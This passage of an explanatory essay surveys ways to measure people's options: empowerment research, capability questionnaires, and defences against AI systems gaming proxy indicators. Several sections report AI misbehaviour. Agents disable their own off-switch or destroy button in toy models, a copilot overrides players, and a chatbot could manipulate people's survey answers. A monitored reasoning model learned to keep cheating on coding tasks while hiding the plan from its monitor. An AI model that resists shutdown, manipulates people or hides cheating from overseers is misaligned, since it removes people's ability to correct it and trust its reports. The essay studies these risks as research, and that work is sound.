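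Adding options can also make a good one harder to find. Suppose Nadia has time to read ten course descriptions, and only one course suits her. If the list has ten courses, she will find it. If a system adds 90 trivial variants and she picks ten descriptions at random, her chance of finding it falls to 10 per cent. The option count has risen tenfold, while the best-option score has not changed.

None of the main rules here lowers a set's score when it gains an option, so none can reflect the harm an extra option may do. Foster notes that the usual case for larger sets assumes that the extra options have some value and that the burden of deciding does not outweigh the benefits. Ferreira and colleagues found that many people doubt this in extreme cases. When a plan with two good hospitals added a terrible one, 55 per cent of respondents said that it gave more freedom, but 28 per cent said that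 it made the plan worse and only 25 per cent that it made it better. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Le Lec and Tarroux in which people valued a set of options less than their favourite option in it, perhaps because they feared choosing badly.

### Whether any rule resists gaming

These rules have an important advantage over the employment rate because closing an option can never raise the score by itself. A system that maximized one of them would not directly raise its score by ending the allowances in the invented town, but it might close one option to pay for others. If the council already funded Nadia's nursing course, a system that maximized the count would replace it with six computing courses.

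To resist gaming, a measure would have to ignore near-copies and useless options, while still giving credit for options whose value its designers had not foreseen. It would include only options that people could find and use even after others had made their own choices, and it would subtract the cost of searching and of likely mistakes. Changing what people want should not raise it. The rules compare as follows:

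| Rule | Ignores near-copies | Ignores useless options | Unaffected by changing what people want | Registers the cost of too many options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | No | No | Yes | No |
| Best option | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Flexibility | Yes | If the list of tastes is right | No | No |
| Diversity | Partly | Only if the weights reflect usefulness | Yes, if the weights are fixed | No |
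| Carter's overall freedom | Mostly | No | Yes | No |

No rule meets all the requirements. Flexibility looks the most promising where evaluators have good information about the tastes people might develop, but it protects only the options that matter under the tastes evaluators list. If they leave out the wish to look after one's own mother, a system has no reason to preserve that option and may remove it to save money. *Freedom and Opportunity* (van Hees and Wissenburg, 1999) argues more generally that measures based on fixed preferences, possible future preferences or the preferences of reasonable people leave important conceptual problems unsolved.

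Even a perfect rule for scoring options would need an accurate list of them, including the ones nobody chose. If the AI system being assessed also compiles the list, it can raise its score by adding options that do not exist.

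## AI systems trained to keep people's options open

In one line of AI research, an assistant predicts how a person's actions would change her surroundings, and its score rises with the number of different outcomes she could bring about. Nobody has to give it a list of her options or tell it what she wants. A robot trained this way might clear a blocked corridor without knowing which room she was heading for.

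### What empowerment measures

The best-known score of this kind is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined in 2005. It measures how much an agent's next few actions can influence the state that follows:

E(s) = max I(A; S′), over all ways of choosing A at random, where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here s is the present state, A is a sequence of T actions and S′ is the state after them. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit), and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty about S′ that remains once the actions are known. The mutual information, I, is H(S′) minus H(S′ | A). Empowerment is the maximum of I over all ways of choosing the actions, so it depends on what the agent could do rather than what it usually does.

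In a deterministic world, the actions determine the outcome, so H(S′ | A) is zero. H(S′) reaches its maximum of log₂ N when all N reachable states are equally likely, so E(s) = log₂ N.

Suppose a woman stands in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid and can step to a neighbouring cell or stay put. She can reach 3 cells in one step, 6 in two and all 9 in four, which gives 1.58, 2.58 and 3.17 bits. Now put boxes she cannot move on the two cells next to her. She can reach only her own cell, so her empowerment is zero. An assistant can slide the box on her right along the wall into the next corner, or down into the centre:

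| Where the box goes | Cells she can reach in two steps | Cells she can reach in four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stays put | 1 (0 bits) | 1 (0 bits) |
| Next corner | 3 (1.58 bits) | 7 (2.81 bits) |
| Centre | 3 (1.58 bits) | 5 (2.32 bits) |

Clearing the centre is better for her, but an assistant that looks only two steps ahead scores both moves the same.

Outcomes that depend only on chance add nothing to empowerment. If two buttons each send her to one of two rooms by a coin toss, she may end up in either room, but H(S′) and H(S′ | A) are both 1, so her empowerment is zero. In a deterministic world, though, empowerment is the counting rule on a logarithmic scale, so near-copies and useless options raise it too.

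### Early experiments

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, simulated a person hemmed in by blocks too heavy for her to move. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see where she wanted to go. One version maximized her empowerment, and others guessed her goal from her movements. These are the results over 100 trials with her in the middle of the grid and a block on each side:

| Assistant | Trials in which she reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
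|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, neither correct | 55% | 3.30 |
| Guesses among all cells | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Guessing the person's goal is faster than maximizing her empowerment when the list of possible goals is short and correct. When the list was long or wrong, the assistant that guessed sometimes put a block on the true goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so both stayed stuck. An assistant that maximized her empowerment would have moved the block out of her way.

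Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, with a software copilot that could override their commands. The copilot earned a reward for successful landings but could not see the landing site. An extra reward for empowerment raised the players' success rate from 17 to 33 per cent. Empowerment itself was too slow to calculate, so the researchers substituted the variance of the craft's final position over ten random simulated flights. When they gave this variance too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, keeping the craft stable when the player wanted to land.

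In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained assistants to increase the number or variety of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. In one grid, assistants that looked far enough ahead learned to hold a door open by standing on a switch. In another, the leader's goal was at the end of a dead-end corridor. Some assistants that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because the leader would have few places to go next from a dead end. Assistants that looked further ahead stayed out of the way.

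Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, took a different approach called attainable utility preservation. Their agent has an ordinary task but pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue other goals:

reward = R(a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

R(a) is the task reward for action a, and Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could do at extra goal i after that action. Suppose there are two extra goals, worth 4 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and pushing a crate into a corner lowers the first to 1 without affecting the second. The total change is 3 and the original total is 10, so with λ at 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 3/10, or about 0.2. The extra goals can be random, and as few as five were enough to discourage side effects. The penalty covers gains as well as losses so that the agent has less reason to avoid being switched off. But the simplest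 version still disabled its off-switch in one of the five test grids, because most of the effect came too late to be counted in the formula.

The penalty protects the agent's own abilities. This helps people when their abilities and the agent's depend on the same thing, such as an unbroken vase. But an agent that can lock and unlock a door keeps its own abilities when it locks someone in, so the penalty doesn't discourage it from doing so.

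### Cooking games and coding assistants

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) dropped the maximum from the definition of empowerment so that the method could scale. Its version, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states when she behaves as she normally does, and an assistant can learn it from experience. The method worked on harder versions of the block task, with up to ten blocks, where the method of Du and colleagues did worse than moving at random. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, the assistant and a cook program trained to imitate people together scored 91 points, compared with 69 when the cook had a random assistant and 39 when it had one that inferred the cook's reward.

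Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and getting what one wants:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

E is effective empowerment, β is how reliably the person picks good actions, e is about 2.718, and J is her average reward. Raising E therefore raises the lower bound on J. The proof assumes a long horizon, a world in which she can eventually reach every state, and goals spread evenly over all states. Because J is an average over those goals, she could still do badly at the one she has.

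Dropping the maximum makes the measure depend on what people actually do again, which is a problem for judging capabilities. Mutual information can never exceed the uncertainty in a person's actions, so someone who always does the same thing has zero effective empowerment however many alternatives she has. By this measure, a man who never breaks his fast is no freer to eat than a man with no food.

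Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models. They trained coding assistants to write only what a programmer would almost certainly have written anyway, and to stop where she has a real decision to make. The method takes existing programs and finds the longest next stretch of code whose estimated probability stays above 2^−η, where the designer sets η. With η at 0.32, the cut-off is about 80 per cent. If the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 99, 95, 90 and 30 per cent, the first three together have a probability of 85 per cent and all four only 25, so the assistant learns to stop after the third.

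In simulations on 554 programming problems, the success rate with one such assistant was more than double the rate with the strongest alternative. Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 programmers, using a looser threshold that people in a pilot had preferred. In this study, 78 per cent of participants said they would rather use the new assistant than an untrained one limited to short suggestions. They accepted 8.1 per cent of the new assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the untrained one's, and deleted less of what they had accepted from the new one.

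Approval and acceptance are usage metrics, and the human study did not measure whether programmers could do more as a result. The training signal is also indirect, because unpredictability is only an upper limit on empowerment. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program can do.

### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure based on goals. A goal is any set of states that a person might conceivably want to bring about. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), they derive a similar measure from a list of axioms and name Sen's capability approach as their inspiration. A person's power in bits is

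I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g

C(g) is the probability that a person would attain goal g if she pursued it, discounted for delay. The suggested value of ζ is 2, which favours reliable options. If she is sure she could attain either of two goals, she has log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. If she has a 50% chance of attaining each of four goals, she has log₂(4 × (½)²), or 0 bits.

C(g) depends on what would happen if a person pursued g, so the meals that the fasting man could have eaten still count. But the assistant then needs a model of how people would behave under goals they may never have had. Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model, which would lead the assistant to overestimate what people can do.

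Unlike any of the main rules for ranking sets, the measure also falls when a menu has too many options. Suppose each option on a menu serves a different goal and people choose somewhat unreliably, with reliability β. The best menu then has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. If β and ζ are both 2, the best menu has about 6 options and scores 1.1 bits. A menu of 100 scores −1.1 bits, less than the 0 bits for a single option, because the person so often picks the wrong one.

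To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over everyone

A larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. In the 2025 paper they set it to 1, so that no gain to one other person can make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options (1 bit of power). They later showed that this protection holds only against gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 others who also start with 1 bit. With ξ at 1, large enough gains to two people would therefore justify the loss. Protecting one resident of a town of 100 against gains to the other 99 requires a ξ of at least 6.6.

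Maximizing this measure can have unwelcome effects. In a toy model, an AI system usually disables a button that would destroy it, because its help is one source of people's power. It usually leaves a pause button working, unless people would press it too often or rely heavily on the system's help. Heitzig and Potham also expect that such a system might give people false beliefs about each other when true beliefs would lead them to coordinate badly. They are unsure whether these effects are undesirable, since the system would cause them only when doing so increases measured human power. This is weak reassurance, because the system would rely on its own estimate of how useful it is.

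### When helping one person traps another

Most of these experiments involve an assistant and one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander. They generated 400 layouts of a 5 × 5 grid and trained assistants to help only the user, either by maximizing the user's effective empowerment over three steps or by guessing the user's goal. This is how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random:

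| What the assistant could do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Guesses the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objectives differ clearly only in the last two rows, where the assistant has more ways to act. Yang and colleagues suggest that freezing the bystander removes movements that interfere with the guessed goal. An assistant that maximizes empowerment already accounts for the bystander's random movement, so it gains less from freezing.

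Sometimes the assistant harmed the bystander by doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user never had a goal in that corner.

An obvious fix is to add the bystander's empowerment to the score. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the bystander had lost empowerment. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. This fix also requires someone to decide how much weight to give each person, and an assistant may not know what every bystander is able to do.

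### Commitments

Many of the things people value most close off other options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer holidays to choose from. An assistant that maximized the family's empowerment might try to stop them from having the child. The copilot that hovered and the assistant that blocked the dead end made simpler versions of this mistake.

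Counting the goals a person can reach helps only partly. A woman who can choose whether to have a child has 1 bit of power over that question, and she loses it when she has one, which gives the assistant a reason to stall. But if the assistant would always stall, she never had the choice, so her score today is higher if it will help her when she asks. Heitzig and Potham's system therefore has a reason to commit in advance to obeying her, and also to ask for confirmation first. In their example, a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time. Asking once raises her discounted chance of getting what she wants from 89 to 96 per cent, and asking a second time lowers it slightly.

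The promise has to be binding, because otherwise the assistant can keep her score up at the moment of choice by putting the choice off. A measure of options alone does not count whether a person has used any of them. This is another reason to judge people's lives by what they achieve as well as what they could have achieved, as Fleurbaey proposes.

### Compared with maximizing an outcome

Maximizing options avoids some of the errors that come with maximizing an outcome. But the theorem about features missing from a score still applies, and an options score has omissions of its own:

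| Error | Maximizing an outcome | Maximizing options |
|---|---|---|
| Closing alternatives to the target | Can raise the score | Lowers the score, if the model includes them and they fall within the horizon |
| Guessing her goal wrongly | Possible if the assistant has to infer it | Does not arise |
| Sacrificing what the score omits | Her options, among other things | Bystanders, later options and how good the options are |
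| Trusting a faulty substitute or model | Possible | Possible, and harder to check because most options leave no trace |
| Obstructing a commitment | No reason to, if the commitment is the target | Can raise the score |

Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some important aspects of power. To limit the damage, they would maximize it only softly, so that the system picks higher-scoring actions more often but not always.

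The evidence for all of this comes from very small settings:

| Work | Tasks | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Five small grids, at most 20 steps each | None |
| Du and colleagues | A grid with blocks, and Lunar Lander | 20 |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues | Grids with doors, apple gathering and a game of tag | None |
| Myers and colleagues | A grid with up to ten blocks, and Overcooked | None |
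| Ellis and colleagues | Competitive programming problems | 18 |
| Heitzig and Potham (2025) | One grid with a key and a locked door, five training runs | None |
| Yang and colleagues | 400 grids of 25 cells | None |

Participants in these studies played 50 rounds of a game with each copilot or used each coding assistant for 15 minutes. That is too little time to make a commitment that the assistant might obstruct, or to lose a skill by relying on it.

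## Asking about options directly and limiting how hard an indicator is pursued

The assistants in those experiments estimated people's options from a model of their surroundings. In a real town it is simpler to ask people what they are able to do. Their answers could replace an indicator such as the employment rate, or serve as a check on it. Another approach is to keep the simple indicator but pursue it less hard. Either remedy has to keep working once an AI system is trying to raise the score, and even a questionnaire that describes people well may not.

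### Questionnaires about what people can do

Health economists developed the ICECAP-A, a five-item questionnaire, to judge the effects of treatments and social care. Its questions cover stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment, and each has four possible answers. For autonomy, the answers range from "I am able to be completely independent" to "I am unable to be at all independent".

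In *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure*, Al-Janabi, Peters and colleagues (2012) gave the ICECAP-A to 418 British adults and also asked them how often they could do the things they wanted in life. Their answers had a correlation of 0.54 with ICECAP-A scores, 0.44 with a standard health questionnaire and 0.30 with a question about happiness. The ICECAP-A therefore seems to track freedom slightly better than the other two measures. Of six such comparisons, the only statistically clear difference was between the ICECAP-A and the happiness question in how well they tracked these answers.

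In *Can capabilities be self-reported?*, Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues (2013) listened to 34 people think aloud while they filled in the questionnaire. One woman was choosy about company but reported that she could have a lot of love and friendship. A capability question should capture this difference between what people have and what they could have. Participants had trouble with 16 of the 170 answers, a slightly higher rate than on the health questionnaire. Some described the love they had instead of the love they could have. Participants also disagreed about whether family commitments limited their independence.

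Adaptation is a more serious worry, because someone who has given up on an option may report that nothing is missing. Ubels and Schlander (2023), in *Measurement invariance and adapted preferences*, looked for signs of it in answers from 6,845 people in five countries. Each person's five answers were related to each other in much the same way whatever their age, sex, education or illness, so it seems reasonable to compare group averages. An earlier study of skin patients could not establish this for different age groups. The method also can't distinguish a real advantage from adaptation that raises all five of a group's answers by a similar amount.

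In *The Development of Capability Indicators*, Anand, Hunter and colleagues (2009) used Nussbaum's list to write a much longer questionnaire, with more than 60 indicators, which 1,048 people in Britain answered. Some questions are about freedom itself, such as whether people feel free to express their political views. Others record a functioning together with the reason for it. Someone who doesn't eat fresh meat, chicken or fish twice a week scores 0 if she can't afford it and 1 if she is a vegetarian. Recording the reason is an easy way to distinguish fasting from starving, but the result depends on which reasons count as obstacles. A person who never meets friends scores 0 if she lacks money but 1 if she lacks time, so a mother with two jobs and no free evenings counts as having the capability.

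The Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, a research centre that develops measures of poverty, has promoted questions about agency, meaning a person's ability to act on her own goals. Respondents say how much control they have over everyday decisions, whether they could make a decision themselves if they wanted to, and why they act as they do. A woman might work because she would get into trouble otherwise, because she fears what others would think, or because she believes it is right, so women with identical jobs can get very different scores. Respondents to an index of women's empowerment in farming found the questions about motives hard, and in a later version they said how similar they were to imaginary women with different motives.

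### Answers that an AI system could change

These questionnaires are starting to inform spending decisions. *An initiative to develop capability-adjusted life years in Sweden (CALY-SWE)* (Meili, Månsdotter and colleagues, 2022) describes one intended for comparing the costs and benefits of social programmes. Once funding depends on the answers, the questionnaire also becomes a target.

A system that talks to people could raise their survey scores by telling them how independent they are. Chatbots can change what people report believing. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had about 2,000 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. That chatbot was arguing for the truth, but a survey score would not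 reward a system for doing so.

Alkire (2015), in *The Capability Approach and Well-Being Measurement for Public Policy*, raises a related problem with indices that weight each functioning by how much people value it. If changing people's values is easier than improving their lives, such an index rewards changing their values.

Answers about concrete obstacles are probably harder to influence than answers about feelings. A chatbot can more easily persuade a woman that she has plenty of opportunities than that there is a bus at seven when there isn't one. But a system that talks to respondents every day and is rewarded based on their answers could distort any self-report.

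### Capability as a hidden variable

Some economists treat capability as a hidden variable and estimate it with a statistical model. In its simplest form, the model has two equations:

y = ah + error

h = bz + other influences

Here h is the hidden capability, y is a functioning that researchers can observe, and z is a condition that helps or hinders people, such as the distance to a school. The strengths of the links are a and b. With several functionings and conditions, researchers can estimate h for each person. *Estimating Basic Capabilities* (Krishnakumar and Ballon, 2008) does this for Bolivian children's capabilities in two areas, knowledge and living conditions.

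Nobody can compare such estimates with real people's true capabilities, so Chávez-Juárez and Krishnakumar (2021), in *CapMod*, built a simulated society in which both functionings and capabilities are known. *Estimating capabilities with structural equation models* reports that, in a simulation of this kind, the estimates agreed well with the true capabilities. Estimates based only on the conditions, z, did better than scores from the full model, which also used the functionings.

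The two kinds of estimate also fail differently when they become targets. If the invented town ended its allowances and 20 students and carers took jobs, an estimate that used employment would wrongly show that they had become more capable of working. An estimate based only on conditions would stay the same, because taking a job doesn't change any of the conditions. But a system could raise that estimate by changing whichever condition was easiest to change. If the model included years of schooling, the system could add a year in which students learned nothing, as it could with learning-adjusted years. The simulation tested how well the estimates described capabilities when nobody was trying to raise them.

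### Offering people a real alternative

A more convincing test of whether people would have chosen differently is to give a random group of them the chance. *Creating Moves to Opportunity* (Bergman, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) did this in an experiment in and around Seattle with poor families who had rent vouchers. Most such families lived in areas where children tended to do badly later in life, perhaps because the families preferred those areas or because something stopped them from leaving. The researchers gave a random group help with finding a flat, dealing with landlords and paying the initial costs. Of these families, 53 per cent moved to a better area, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

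Both groups had the same vouchers, so about 38 in every 100 families had been missing an option they would have taken, which no record of where families lived could have shown.

This test would be harder for an AI system to defeat than a survey, because the system would have to change what people do when something real is at stake. It could still make the offer unattractive or talk people out of accepting. A separate body should therefore design the offers and keep the list of recipients secret. The test also shows only whether people want the particular alternative offered. A family that turns down a flat in the suburbs may badly want to move to another city. People who refuse may also have stopped hoping for something better, like some of the teenagers in Burchardt's study who could have stayed in education.

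### Changing the indicator or stopping in time

The other remedies leave the indicator imperfect but limit the damage it does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the proxy as conditions change. Suppose another £1,000 of council spending would add 2 units of true value if spent on job subsidies, 3 on buses and 5 on childcare. The proxy would then include only subsidies and childcare, which have the lowest and highest returns, and bus spending would stay fixed. The system would move money from subsidies to childcare until the returns changed, then get a new proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their compactness condition, this process leads to the best feasible state.

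Neth doubts that anyone could carry it out. The designers would need to measure every feature that matters and its effect on true value at each step, and people use proxies because they can't do that. The designers would also have to hold constant the features outside the proxy, some of which they may not be able to observe.

Neth finds a more modest rule more plausible: pursue the best available proxy, stop when things start to get worse, then build a better proxy and begin again. The rule requires knowing only whether true value is rising or falling. It doesn't guarantee the best result, or even an improvement, since things may get worse from the first step.

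Even the direction can be hard to know. Harm may appear late or have another cause, such as a recession that begins in the same month as the programme. If a system adjusts its policy every week and the town surveys people once a year, it can make 52 changes before anyone learns the effects of the first. The rule also assumes that the system will let people switch it off, and that the officials in charge are free to do so. An agency with a legal duty to raise employment may have to carry on.

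### Several indicators at once

Using several indicators makes it harder to do well by exploiting the faults of one. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and optimized a language model against cautious combinations of their scores, such as the lowest. When the system only had to pick the best of many answers, this almost eliminated over-optimization. But Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that these groups of reward models still failed where all the members shared an error. Employment, earnings and tax receipts would share an error, because all three can rise when a carer loses her allowance.

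The way an index combines its indicators can create new faults. Alkire describes a poverty measure that counts people as poor only if they lack at least a certain share of the functionings on a list. This leaves room for choice, since someone who is fasting but lacks nothing else isn't counted as poor. The index is the share of people counted as poor multiplied by the average share of functionings they lack.

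Suppose the measure covers ten functionings and counts people as poor if they lack at least a third of them. A man who lacks four adds 0.4 to the total, before dividing by the population. If the government provides one of the four, he no longer counts as poor and adds nothing. Providing one functioning to a woman who lacks eight lowers her contribution only from 0.8 to 0.7. The measure does fall when the very poorest get help, as Alkire intends, but a system built to minimize it would lower it four times as much by helping the man first.

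### Choosing at random among good policies

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary options, such as the policies that councils have tried before, and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction, q. No option is then more than 1/q times as likely as it would be in a random draw from the whole distribution, so

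expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of a random draw

If one policy in 1,000 would be disastrous and q is a tenth, the chance of choosing it is at most 1 per cent. A maximizer would always choose it if it had the highest score. The 1 per cent limit holds even if the designers don't know which policy is disastrous or why it scores so high.

The protection depends on the starting list. If 5 per cent of past policies raised employment by removing options, and all of them are in the top tenth, they make up half of the policies the quantilizer chooses from. Repetition also weakens the guarantee. A system that runs an independent 1 per cent risk of disaster each week has a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster in 100 weeks. Lowering q to get better scores raises the risk further, so a quantilizer suits occasional decisions among familiar policies better than a constant search for new ones.

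### Indicators kept only for checking

Designers can also keep an indicator out of the system's training and use it only to check the results. Some of the best evidence comes from schools. In the 1990s Kentucky rewarded schools for higher scores on a state test. Koretz and Barron (1998) report that fourth-grade reading scores on that test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years. On a national test that carried no rewards, Kentucky's fourth-graders did not improve.

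Such a check can also suggest that rewarding one outcome has not harmed others. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) tested bonuses in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh for teachers whose pupils improved in mathematics and language. The pupils also did better in science and social studies, which earned no bonus, so their teachers had apparently not neglected those subjects.

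A check loses much of its value once it becomes part of the training. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) describes a model whose written reasoning often revealed that it planned to cheat on programming tasks. When OpenAI researchers strongly penalized such reasoning, the model learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

The same thing can happen more slowly if people keep trying new versions until one passes. If each harmful policy has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck and a team tests 20, the chance that at least one passes is 88 per cent. A held-back survey therefore works best if few people see the results and they respond to a failure by investigating the policy instead of trying a slight variation.

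### An employment programme with a held-back survey

Suppose an AI system sets policy for the invented town of 100 adults and is scored on the employment rate. A separate office asks all the adults whether they could take a job if they wanted one and whether they could manage without one, but never shows the system their answers. Anyone who says yes to both questions has a choice about whether to work.

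At first, 50 people have a choice: the 12 students, the 8 carers, 20 workers who could claim the study allowance and 10 workers with enough savings. The 15 parents can manage without a job but can't take one until they have childcare.

| Policy | Employment rate | Adults with a choice |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 50 |
| Fund childcare | 70% | 65 |
| End both allowances | 80% | 10 |
| Fund childcare and end only the care allowance | 78% | 57 |

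The survey easily reveals the problem with the third policy, which would rank first on the employment rate alone. But the fourth policy would pass if the office looked only at the total number of people with a choice, because the parents who gained one outnumber the eight carers, who all lost theirs. To catch this, the office has to publish results for each group.

In a city, the office would have to rely on a sample. With 400 people in each of two surveys, a change of less than about 7 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The office would therefore probably not notice the effect of ending a payment that 3 per cent of adults depend on, even if all of them lost their only alternative to a job.

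The survey also counts a miserable job as an option, and it wouldn't detect a loss of freedom unrelated to work, such as being unable to move house. If the system ran the town's advice service, it might persuade people that they could manage without a job when they couldn't. The office could detect this by restoring the care allowance to a random half of the former carers. If most of that half left their jobs and the other half stayed, the jobs had not been a free choice, whatever the carers had said in the survey.

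### The case for simple indicators

Asking people about their options costs money, whereas an employment office already has its figures. The survey by Anand and colleagues took people about 20 minutes. Interviewers for the 2012 ICECAP-A study made up to nine attempts to reach each person selected, and about half took part.

In Neth's framework, measuring and pursuing true value is worthwhile only if it uses up less value than maximizing the proxy loses. In the earlier example with two features, the best state was worth about 6.6 and maximizing the proxy led to a state worth about 4.2, so it would be worth giving up at most about 2.4 to measure and pursue true value instead. When maximizing the proxy loses little, using the simple number is better.

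Simple indicators also make officials easier to hold to account. Alkire wants measures for public policy to be understandable, easy to describe and easy to replicate. A voter can see that employment fell from 70 to 65 per cent. Few voters could check a score for a hidden variable, and a minister could blame a bad score on the model.

Waiting for a perfect measure also does harm. If funding childcare could still raise employment, parents who want jobs would lose years of work during the wait. A check is most useful later, when improvements like this run out.

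### The best-supported combination

The evidence favours keeping a simple indicator as the target and having a separate body survey people's options, with results for each group. That body should check the answers with occasional randomized offers and have the power to stop the system. Barring the system from the most harmful ways to raise its score, such as cutting allowances, also helps. Held-back tests have the strongest support, because they have exposed problems in some real programmes and cleared others. Quantilizing is a useful addition where past policies were mostly decent, but its support comes from a proof rather than from use on people. Continually updating the proxy has the weakest case, for the reasons Neth gives.

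The audit tests were in schools, the randomized offers were in housing, and the experiments with several reward models used language models. None of these trials tested the remedies together on an AI system making decisions about people's lives. The Swiss refugee trial came close, because it had a real algorithm and a random comparison group, but the benefits it measured all concerned work. Asking both groups the five ICECAP-A questions would have helped show whether the refugees who worked more also had more options.
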